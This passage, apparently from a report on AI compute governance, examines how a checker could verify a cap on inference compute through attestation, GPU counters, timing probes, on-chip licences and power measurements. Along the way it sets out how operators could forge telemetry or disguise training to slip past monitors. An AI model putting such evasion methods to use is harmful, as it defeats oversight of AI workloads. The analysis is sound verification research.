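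Outsiders can verify little of the hardware design. Gu and colleagues found that protected mode hid nearly all of an H100's control registers from the host machine, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do. They also found that some information about commands travels unencrypted between the processor and the GPU, where the host could interfere with it. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Some security components have open designs, but no leading AI chip does.

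The checker must also be able to match the hash in the report to code that someone has read. Ideally, anyone could compile the published source code and get exactly the same program. Gloria Z notes that this is not yet the norm, and AI companies treat much of their serving software as a trade secret. The checker could inspect secret code under supervision, but other parties would then have to trust the checker. Every update would also need a new review and a new approved hash.

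Verification is harder for large models because they run on many GPUs. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU protected mode on Hopper servers, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. For a model spread over several servers, the checker would need an attestation report from each server and a meter that covers them all.

A more basic problem is that researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated protections of this kind on current hardware. Vendors say their products largely do not promise to stop such attacks. NVIDIA aims to resist basic physical attacks, such as using a device to eavesdrop on the connection between the processor and the GPU, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Asad and colleagues likewise assume that whoever houses the machine will not tamper with it.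 They therefore rely on a cloud company not to tamper with the hardware even when it also runs the host software, a role in which they do not trust it.

That assumption is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a curious administrator, but much weaker when the operator owns the data centre and has months of unsupervised access to the machines. Locked cages and cameras would help only if the checker controlled them. Alternatively, a neutral company could house the machines. Attestation therefore gives much stronger evidence to a regulator auditing a firm that rents from an independent cloud provider than to a government auditing a rival's own data centre.

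Even a perfect attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so an operator could run the rest of the task on another machine.

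## Usage counters and limits built into chips

GPUs have built-in counters that record how busy their parts are, whatever program is running. Data-centre staff use them to find idle or badly used machines. If the operator could not change the readings, a verifier could use them as a second measurement of the work, alongside an attested program's count of the tokens it handles.

### What a GPU reports

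NVIDIA's GPUs offer a basic set of readings and a more detailed one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine basic readings that software can collect without slowing the chip. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the server. The detailed readings come from performance counters. Operators can collect them with DCGM, monitoring software that, according to NVIDIA, samples once a second by default and at most ten times a second.

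Most of these readings are percentages of time or of clock cycles. The definitions below follow Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, two guides for people who run GPU clusters. A streaming multiprocessor is one of many identical blocks of arithmetic units on the chip, and its tensor cores are the units that multiply matrices.

| Reading | What it measures |
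|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of cycles in which a multiprocessor had work |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which the GPU's main memory was moving data |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second |
| Power draw | Watts, which add up to energy over time |

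GPU utilisation is the least useful of these for counting compute. It reads 100% if a program is always running, even one that leaves most of the chip idle. The H20 described earlier used only 12% of its peak arithmetic throughput while generating text for 64 sequences, but its GPU utilisation would probably have been close to 100%.

Percentages of time and percentages of cycles also aren't directly comparable. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) expected multiprocessor utilisation never to exceed GPU utilisation, but found in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that it sometimes did. They point out that the number of cycles depends on clock frequency, which changes as the chip runs.

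### Estimating operations

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines tensor activity with clock speed to estimate what fraction of its peak arithmetic a chip is using. Multiplying that fraction by the peak rate and the time gives a number of operations:

operations ≈ tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ full clock speed) × peak rate × time.

Suppose an A100 runs for 170 seconds with its tensor cores active in 40% of cycles and its clock at 75% of full speed. It is then working at 30% of its peak of 312 trillion operations a second, and the estimate is

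0.40 × 0.75 × 312 × 10^12 × 170 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations,

which is the whole allowance in the example of a 1,000,000-token cap on a model with 8 billion parameters.

The A100's peak is twice as high with 8-bit integers, so the same readings could mean 3.2 × 10^16 operations. The checker therefore needs to learn the number format from another source. The estimate also covers operations executed, so using it to check a cap on the operations the model requires would need a correction.

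The reading omits work done outside the tensor cores, but a normal language model does little such work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic. An operator could hide more work from the reading by moving it to the chip's general-purpose units, but the model would run far more slowly.

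Software developers can get much more detail from a profiler, a tool that examines each small program the GPU runs, but it slows the work too much for routine use. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which used a profiler to recognise types of inference and increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. A 170-second job would then take between 37 minutes and two and a half hours.

### Who reads the counters

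Monitoring software gets its readings through the GPU's driver, which runs on a machine the operator usually controls. An operator could multiply every tensor reading by 0.7 before passing it on. A task of 1,000,000 tokens would then look like one of about 700,000, and the readings would still rise and fall naturally.

Monfared and colleagues write that someone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. Ansari similarly writes that NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and that software can reach them through the chip's firmware.

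Rahman and Tajdari describe what would have to change before a regulator could rely on the readings. The monitoring program would have to read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter. The hardware would have to sign the readings with a built-in key, with the same defence against replay as an attestation report. The machine would also have to prove that it had started the approved monitoring program.

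### Counters in confidential mode

Attestation could supply the last of these protections, and an attested program could read the counters and sign the results. But the H100 turns off its performance counters in full confidential mode, so a checker cannot get detailed hardware readings while the program is protected. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that someone watching the counters could infer what the protected program was doing.

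The August 2025 edition of their white paper applies the same rule to Blackwell, so the restriction presumably also holds on the B300, a later Blackwell chip. The white paper does not cover Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Each server has a small management computer that technicians use remotely. It can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters, but in a protected machine it gets only anonymous information about the card's health. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not list what this includes. Temperature is probably part of it, but temperature would not show whether a chip had processed 900,000 tokens or 1,300,000.

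NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption and leaves the counters on. A checker could ask an operator to use it, but that would reopen the leak that full confidential mode closes. A better arrangement, which neither mode in the white paper provides, would let only the attested program read the counters and release a single total when the task ends, since one total reveals much less than a reading every tenth of a second.

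### Recognising the kind of work

Rahman and Tajdari asked a simpler question, whether a GPU is training a model. Training leaves a physical trace because the chip must compute how to adjust each parameter as well as run the model. Computing the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much as inference on the same number.

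The researchers recorded the nine basic readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, made of 400 decision trees, examined 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right in 98.2% of cases and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training.

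Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari then did so over five rounds. In each round they disguised training in new ways, such as slowing the clock or mixing training with inference, and retrained the classifier on the disguises. To estimate how well it would detect an unforeseen disguise, they left one family of disguises out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family.

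The classifier did well on most of the 20 families and caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. The hardest cases came in the last round, when the attacker could study the previous classifier. One attack ran a copy of that classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Against unseen attacks of this sort, the retrained classifier detected 87% of full-model training and 43% of training that changed only a small set of added parameters. All these results assume that nobody falsified the readings. The tests used only NVIDIA chips, with no more than eight in one machine.

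Even a perfect version of this classifier would not verify a cap on inference, because it would correctly label both a task that used 900,000 tokens and one that used 1,300,000 as inference. Its design also discards some information about quantity. To separate training from inference, it uses only patterns over time and ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that an operator cannot fool it by imitating another chip's typical levels. It could help a checker confirm that chips declared for inference were not training a model.

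GPU readings also miss work done elsewhere in the server. On one desktop machine, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall. The two readings rose and fell together closely during ordinary work, but some disguised runs used another 180 to 230 watts outside the GPU, mostly in the CPU.

### Timing test puzzles

Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted counters altogether. The checker sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should come late. They built four such probes:

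| Probe | What the GPU must do | What delays the answer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one gives a hash below a target | Other work competing for arithmetic and memory | T4 |
| Delay puzzle | Square large numbers repeatedly, with each step needing the last result | Other work on the general-purpose units | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Other work on the tensor cores | H100 |
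| Memory check | Hash a large block of random data stored in the GPU's memory | Moving the data out to make room for a model | H100 |

The checker can verify a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, it picks a random vector x and compares A × (B × x) with C × x. A full multiplication of this size takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, while the five rounds of checking that Monfared and colleagues used take about 3 × 10^10.

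Running a language model alongside the puzzles slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. But the time needed to solve a hash puzzle is random. It follows an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average. If a puzzle takes an idle chip 10 seconds on average, about one answer in seven will still take more than 20 seconds. To measure the average to within 5%, the checker needs about 400 answers. The matrix puzzle has the same problem, while the delay puzzle's times are much steadier.

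The memory check gave the clearest signal. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and asked for a hash of it at unpredictable times. When the data was in the server's main memory instead, the hash took over 350 milliseconds longer to return. A model with 72 billion parameters displaced part of the data, which the check detected from the delay.

Filling part of a chip's memory with random data only blocks models that are too large for the remaining space. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the check leaves 20 free. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an operator could run it alongside the random data and still pass. Filling all the memory would prevent this but leave no room for the declared work.

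The other probes take up capacity on the chip they measure. Over ten minutes of continuous inference, the hash and delay puzzles noticeably reduced the number of tokens the model generated, and all three kinds of puzzle raised power use. Sending puzzles only occasionally would reduce this overhead, but the operator could pause its other work whenever one arrived.

Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators and say that the measurements are not designed to prove correct execution. They set no alarm thresholds and report no rates of false or missed alarms. A more basic problem for verifying a cap is that a slow answer shows that a chip was busy at one moment, but not how many operations it performed or which task they were for.

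### A processor that counts operations across chips

Current chips were not built to give outsiders convincing evidence of their use, so some researchers propose adding hardware for that purpose. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a small guarantee processor that monitors an AI chip. Its design would be open to inspection, and a sealed enclosure around both would reveal tampering or disable the chip in response. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component called the interlock, so the operator cannot bypass the guarantee processor when sending work to the chip.

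The interlock keeps a log with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. The procedure is as follows:

1. The operator turns every chip off and on again, which erases stored data.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its operation count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock puts the whole log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips it did not know about. For those it did, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
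5. When a result leaves the system, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log.

Recording a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

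Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log would take a few hundred bytes for a task on eight chips and about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips. A chip may keep computing while it sends a long result, after the log has gone out. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this computation to the count in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds the allowance.

This procedure combines counts from many chips but does not produce the individual counts. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock already has each chip's count, and suggest taking it from performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or an estimate based on power. The total can be no more accurate than these sources.

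Data from outside the system can also carry hidden work, as in the earlier example of notes pasted into a new request. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor check where such data came from, or that the system delay it, perhaps for months. The interlock would admit small amounts without either step but log them. These rules suit training runs, which read huge files prepared long before. But an inference task may begin with a question typed a second ago, and a limit on unexplained data low enough to block a page of notes would also block ordinary prompts.

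The count can also omit work whose results are never used, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. Suppose ten separate chips each spend 100,000 tokens on a problem and a person picks the best answer. The certificate for that answer would show 100,000 tokens' worth of operations, although the task used 1,000,000. To find the total, a checker would need the certificate for every output or the final count from every chip. If another chip in the system had instead read all ten answers to choose between them, its log would include all the work.

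### Licences for a set amount of work

A chip could also enforce a limit itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on an August 2024 workshop, describes chips that need a digital licence to run. Each chip has a built-in meter that tracks its work. Once the chip has done the licensed amount, it stops or slows down until the operator obtains another licence.

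The chip checks three things before it accepts a licence. A signature from the licensing authority shows that the licence is genuine. A serial number higher than the last one used shows that the operator is not reusing an old licence. A device number shows that the licence belongs to this chip. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent.

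Researchers have not settled what the meter should count. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point operations, integer operations, memory traffic, energy and clock cycles among the candidates. A meter for floating-point operations alone would miss a model running on 8-bit integers. In an earlier proposal, Petrie favours clock cycles because they are easy to count and harder to falsify. But cycles pass whether or not the arithmetic units are busy, so counting them, like counting chip-seconds, does not measure how much arithmetic the chip did. A licence with enough cycles for 1,000,000 tokens at 30% of an A100's peak would allow about 3.3 million at full peak.

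To enforce a cap on a single task, a chip would have to stop completely when its licence runs out. Ansari cites a proposal to cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. That would make training a large model impractical, but a job that normally takes 170 seconds would still finish in 4.7 hours.

### How close the hardware is

Ansari classes on-chip counting, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licences as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype, but it takes detailed power measurements and does not count operations across chips.

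There are three ways to build an on-chip meter in Ansari's comparison, and each has a serious weakness:

- Designers could spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for defences against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.
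- A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to defend, but an attacker has only one thing to break. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip to route all its data through such a processor.
- Reusing the counters in existing chips is the cheapest approach and the weakest against a determined operator. Ansari would use it only where a domestic regulator is dealing with cooperative companies.

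Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding the hardware to existing machines, for example by replacing each server's network card, could be faster. O'Gara and colleagues stress that companies are meanwhile installing more chips without any such mechanism.

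Maintenance is another obstacle because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a technician cannot repair one inside an enclosure that must stay shut. O'Gara and colleagues also worry about false alarms. A tamper sensor that rarely misfires on one chip could still cause frequent stoppages in a cluster of thousands.

Ansari argues that physical attacks do not scale. A government laboratory might be able to open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. This argument is reassuring for a limit on training, which needs thousands of chips, but much less so for a cap on one task, because a single altered A100 could be enough to break it. Running at 30% of its peak, that chip could do each day about 500 times the work allowed in the 1,000,000-token example. Ansari also notes that most of these mechanisms target training, and that researchers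 have yet to produce a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

### One task among many

Even a perfect meter built into a chip would count the chip's total work without separating it by task. *DCGM-Exporter*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes two jobs taking turns on one GPU that was 95% busy. The monitoring software reported 95% for each job. Separating the work is even harder for language models, because a server normally puts tokens from many customers into the same matrix multiplication, and the hardware doesn't mark which part belongs to which task.

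FlexHEG's counting rule would attribute too much compute to each task, because once a chip has handled a piece of data, the interlock must treat everything the chip computes afterwards as if it may depend on that data. If 64 tasks of equal size shared a chip, the certificate for any one of them could show up to 64 times its own work. This overcounting would not let an operator hide work, but it would prevent an honest operator from showing that it had kept to the cap. A licence is no more precise about individual tasks, since it limits only the chip's total and lets the operator divide that total among tasks.

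The simplest remedy is to give the task its own chips, restart them before it begins, and read the count when it ends. This wastes a lot of hardware, because a chip generating text for only one conversation leaves most of its arithmetic units idle.

Petrie and Aarne describe another FlexHEG feature that might help when chips serve several tasks. The operator's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample to check the declarations. In a shared matrix multiplication, each token has its own row, so the software could label each row with a task. Recomputing a row would confirm the arithmetic but not the label, so an operator could label 400,000 tokens from a capped task as belonging to another job. The checker would need attested software or some other reason to trust the labels.

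If the labels were trustworthy, the chip's total would serve as a check on their sum, because the operations declared for all tasks should add up to everything the chip did. The meter's margin of error would have to be very small. An A100 at 30% of its peak performs about 3.4 × 10^17 operations in an hour. With a 5% margin of error, up to 1.7 × 10^16 operations could go unexplained, which is slightly more than the entire cap.

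## Power draw and other physical measurements

A meter on a chip's power supply can be kept outside the operator's control, unlike the counters built into the chip. Kimpson and colleagues note that inspectors could add such meters to existing data centres and secure them against tampering. Every operation also uses some energy, so any undeclared work adds to the total.

The difficulty is converting energy into operations. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the power that chips draw over time and multiplying it by their efficiency in operations per joule. They warn that efficiency is hard to determine because it depends in complex ways on power draw and other properties of the chip. In the example of a 1,000,000-token cap on a model with 8 billion parameters, the 1.6 × 10^16 operations could take about 18 or about 35 kilojoules on an A100, depending mostly on which numbers the chip is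 multiplying.

### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch on or off. Kimpson and colleagues begin with the standard formula for the power this takes:

switching power = α × C × V² × f.

C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits, which determines how much electric charge it takes to switch them. α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of clock cycles per second. A chip that completes N operations per cycle performs N × f operations a second, so

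energy per operation = (α × C × V² × f) ÷ (N × f) = α × C × V² ÷ N.

Clock speed cancels out, so a slower clock does not in itself make an operation use less energy. The operator can influence all the remaining factors, and an outside meter doesn't measure any of them.

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much these influences matter by multiplying matrices of one fixed size on an A100. They tried every combination of five number formats, six data patterns and two ways of using memory.

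| What changes | Range tested | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5 times |
| Data | All zeros to patterns that flip every bit | 1.88 times |
| Memory use | Data reused on the chip or streamed from main memory | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | Not tested | About 1.5 times, an estimate |

Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for bit-flipping patterns in 32-bit format. The voltage figure is an estimate because voltage follows the chip's clock, which the computing centre did not let the researchers control.

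Memory use made little difference in this test because multiplying large matrices takes many operations for each number fetched from memory. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in work limited by memory speed, which includes much of token generation.

The least intuitive influence on power draw is the data being processed. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of an A100 multiplying two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices. When all the entries in each matrix were the same, the chip drew about 239 watts. With random entries it drew about 398 watts, 67% more, and ran about 4% slower, although the number of operations was identical. A circuit uses little energy when its inputs stay the same from one cycle to the next, and random numbers keep changing them.

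Other chips behave similarly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which Gregersen and colleagues varied the data on an A100 and repeated some tests on three other NVIDIA GPUs. Power draw changed by nearly 40%.

### A bound on undeclared work

Suppose an operator declares some 16-bit work, and the checker knows how much energy the machine used. On an A100, an honest operator could have used 2.19 picojoules per operation for the declared work, so the checker has to accept any total up to that level. A cheating operator could run the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation and use the remaining energy for other work.

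Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work this makes possible, as a share of the machine's capacity. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran in its declared format. Energy sets one limit:

energy limit = h × (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_cov + ΔE ÷ (r_cov × C_max).

Time sets another, because undeclared work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

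capacity limit = (1 − h) × g.

The undeclared work cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared work as a share of the machine's capacity | The operator chooses it |
| C_max | Most operations the machine could do in the period, in the declared format | 312 trillion × seconds |
| r_hi | Highest energy per declared operation | 2.19 pJ |
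| r_lo | Lowest energy per declared operation | 1.10 pJ |
| r_cov | Lowest energy that one undeclared operation adds | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔE | Uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computation | 41.2 watts × seconds |
| g | Peak speed of the undeclared format divided by that of the declared format | 624 ÷ 312 = 2 |

The overhead figure comes from measurements of an idle A100, which drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Widening this range by 5% at each end to allow for reading errors gives a spread of 41.2 watts.

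The measurement of r_cov used a fixed amount of declared work in a series of 10-second windows, with different amounts of undeclared 8-bit work added. Total energy rose linearly, by about 0.53 picojoules per added operation. r_cov was set to 0.51 picojoules, the lower end of the statistical margin, because a lower value allows for more undeclared work and so does not understate the risk.

With these numbers, the first part of the energy limit is h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 2.14h. In the second part the length of the period cancels out, which leaves

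41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10^-12 × 312 × 10^12) = 0.26.

The two limits are therefore

energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26,

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h).

If the declared work takes up 10% of the machine, the energy limit is 0.47 and the capacity limit is 1.8, so the undeclared work can be at most 0.47 of capacity. At 80%, the declared work can hide more undeclared energy use, which raises the energy limit to 1.97, but the capacity limit falls to 0.4. The worst case is a declared share of h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16.

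A bound above 1 is possible because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations and the undeclared work uses 8-bit integers, which the chip can process twice as fast. Such a bound means that the energy reading alone does not rule out more undeclared operations than the machine could perform by doing only 16-bit work for the whole period.

The 1.16 figure assumes that the declared work and the undeclared work both draw the least power possible while overhead is also at its lowest, and nobody has shown that this combination can occur on a real machine. Kimpson and colleagues showed that an operator can hide at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case on this hardware is between 0.41 and 1.16.

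### How further checks reduce the bound

The checker could re-execute the declared work on its own A100 and measure the energy used per operation. The operator could then no longer claim that low-energy work had used a lot of energy. Some uncertainty would remain because no two machines are identical. Kimpson and colleagues found that A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, and they assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the operator's machine and the checker's. Replacing the range of 1.09 in the formula with 0.05 lowers the bound to 0.34. If less similar hardware raised the difference to 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

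For this improvement, the checker has to know how the work used memory and the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. The clock speed matters because the voltage depends on it. If the operator can choose a different voltage, the energy per operation may differ by about half between the two machines, and the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to learn the clock speed: a signed report from the chip, a rule that fixes the clock for the whole facility, or an antenna that picks up the chip's radio emissions. None is ready for use today, so the lower bounds are conditional too.

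A checker can reduce the bound further by assuming that the undeclared work uses more energy per operation. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with an 8-bit version of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, processing real text. The more efficient of the two configurations they tested used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If all undeclared work uses at least this much, the same spare energy can power only about a fifth as many operations, and the bound falls to 0.071.

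For a cap on inference, it is reasonable to assume that the undeclared work involves a language model. It is less certain that every model uses as much energy per operation as these two configurations, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim this.

The last reduction comes from narrowing the range of possible overhead. A chip that is working throughout the period cannot be cold, so the checker can exclude the lowest idle readings. This reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the bound to 0.059. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. If the checker had a trusted way to measure the overhead directly, the bound would be about 0.03.

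Kimpson and colleagues also consider a checker who knows that the undeclared work uses a 16-bit format. Without any of the other checks, this knowledge lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66. They justify the assumption for secret training of a frontier model, which probably requires 16-bit numbers. The assumption is much weaker for inference, because operators have good reason to use 8 bits anyway. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models and found that the 8-bit versions used about a quarter less energy with almost no change in benchmark scores.

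### What the bound means for one task

At its 16-bit peak, an A100 can perform about 1.12 × 10^18 operations in an hour, about 70 times the 1.6 × 10^16 operations the example cap allows. Each bound can therefore be restated as a number of capped tasks.

| What the checker knows or assumes | Bound | Capped tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 81 |
| Also the cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed and memory use | 0.34 | 24 |
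| Also that undeclared work costs at least 2.53 pJ per operation | 0.071 | 5 |
| Also that the chip was never cold | 0.059 | 4 |

The demonstrated 0.41 corresponds to about 29 capped tasks. This scaling is illustrative, because it extends measurements from windows of a few seconds to a full hour and assumes that the operator chooses the most favourable level of declared work throughout. The top two rows also assume that the undeclared work draws as little power as multiplication by zero, so an operator running a real model would probably fit in fewer tasks.

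Metering a shorter period helps. Suppose the checker meters one A100 only for the 170 seconds while it runs the declared task at 30% of its peak. The energy limit is then 2.14 × 0.30 + 0.26 = 0.90, or 4.8 × 10^16 operations, enough for three more tasks of the same size. Under all the conditions in the bottom row, the limit is about 0.046, or about 150,000 tokens. A checker could reasonably use that figure by lowering the cap by 15% to leave room for error. But this works only if no other task shares the chip, and it doesn't cover anything the operator runs before or after the metered period.

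The numbers are also likely to differ in practice. All the measurements come from one model of GPU. The researchers' A100s ran below their published peak speeds, and using the measured speeds lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91. However, the researchers read the energy from the A100's own counter, which was acceptable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power supply losses, making the overhead more uncertain. The formula has not yet been extended to a facility with many chips, where the operator could choose how to divide the declared work among them.

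### Identifying work from the current

The formula uses only the total energy over a period, but how power rises and falls as a program runs can also reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the cables that power an NVIDIA H200. The coil detects the magnetic field of a changing current.

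The dataset contains 1,610 traces, each five seconds long and sampled ten million times a second. Of these, 930 are of ordinary work: inference and three kinds of training on 17 open models, plus 25 other jobs such as sorting numbers. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training is recognisable mainly by periodic dips in the current. These occur when the chip updates the model's parameters, because it spends much of each update moving data.

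In the other 680 traces, the researchers tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training for every method except one, which occasionally updates a small set of added parameters amid a lot of inference. For that method, it detected 48% to 88%, and at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% on the models with reported speeds.

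The study used a single GPU, and its inference traces cover only prompt processing, not token generation. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, like Rahman and Tajdari's, identifies the kind of work but not the amount. The probe also does not register steady current.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a stricter test of whether the current matches the work the operator declared. The checker first records the chip's current during each kind of declared work, and later raises an alarm if the current departs from those recordings, so the checker doesn't have to predict how an operator might cheat.

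Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours and hid short bursts of training inside declared inference. His monitor detected all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of them, the monitor flagged all prompt processing as undeclared, which would at least alert the checker to the mistake. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, and the monitor missed every window of one kind of disguised training while raising no extra alarms on declared work. The checker therefore has to supervise the recordings and periodically test the monitor with work that should trigger it. The experiments used one small model (168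 million parameters). An operator with many models would need recordings for each.

An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work, so extra tokens from the declared model would probably not cause one. If the operator also had to declare when each job ran, the checker could look for token generation at times when the chip was supposed to be idle. Kimpson did not test this, but it would let the probe roughly measure how long the task ran. The probe would still not give the number of tokens, because a chip can generate text for one request or dozens at once.

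Meters farther from the chip have the same limitation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data centre and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. However, their method does not measure how much inference took place.

### Energy as a budget unit

A checker can verify a cap stated in joules more directly than one stated in tokens or operations, because a trusted meter measures energy. The checker does not need to account for the number format, the data or the voltage, because the cap applies to energy however the chip uses it.

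The parties would still have to agree on which energy use to count. By Google's figures, cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, serving AI uses about 1.7 times as much energy as the active chips alone, once idle machines, other server parts and cooling are included. The meter also has to measure all the power supplied. Kimpson's probe missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. If several tasks share a chip, someone has to divide the energy among them, as with a reading from a counter.

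Energy is a much worse proxy for computation. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* tested 86 open models and found that, even excluding extremes, energy per generated token varied by a factor of 3 to 10 between setups on the same hardware. Two Gemma models that wrote answers of nearly the same length differed by a factor of 23 in total energy. In 18% to 24% of pairwise comparisons between setups, the one that generated more tokens used less energy.

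Energy use also depends on the number and length of the calls. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) separates the energy of a request into a fixed part and a part that grows with each generated token. A longer answer spreads the fixed part over more tokens, which lowers the average energy per token. An agent that generates 100,000 tokens in 1,000 short calls may therefore use more energy than one that generates them in ten longer calls. In very long answers, the growing cache raises the average again.

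The conversion can be accurate if the checker knows enough about how the model ran. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, predict the energy of token generation with this formula:

energy per token = c + a × (W ÷ B) + b × K + P × t.

W is the amount of data in the model's parameters, and B is the number of requests the chip generates tokens for at the same time. K is the amount of cached data the chip reads and writes for each token, and t is the time per token. The other four values are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model and machine.

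W is divided by B because the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for every request in the batch. An 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format has 16 gigabytes of parameters, so the chip fetches 16 gigabytes per token when it serves one request, but only 0.25 gigabytes per token when it serves 64 together. Batching doesn't reduce the cached data fetched per token, because each request has its own.

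Niu and colleagues fitted the constants on some combinations of batch size and text length, then predicted the energy for others. Across three models and two types of NVIDIA GPU, the predicted average energy was within 3.73% of the measured value. This accuracy required both the data and the time. On the newer GPU, predictions from time alone were wrong by up to 29%, and predictions from data alone by up to 35%. The tests did not include prompt processing.

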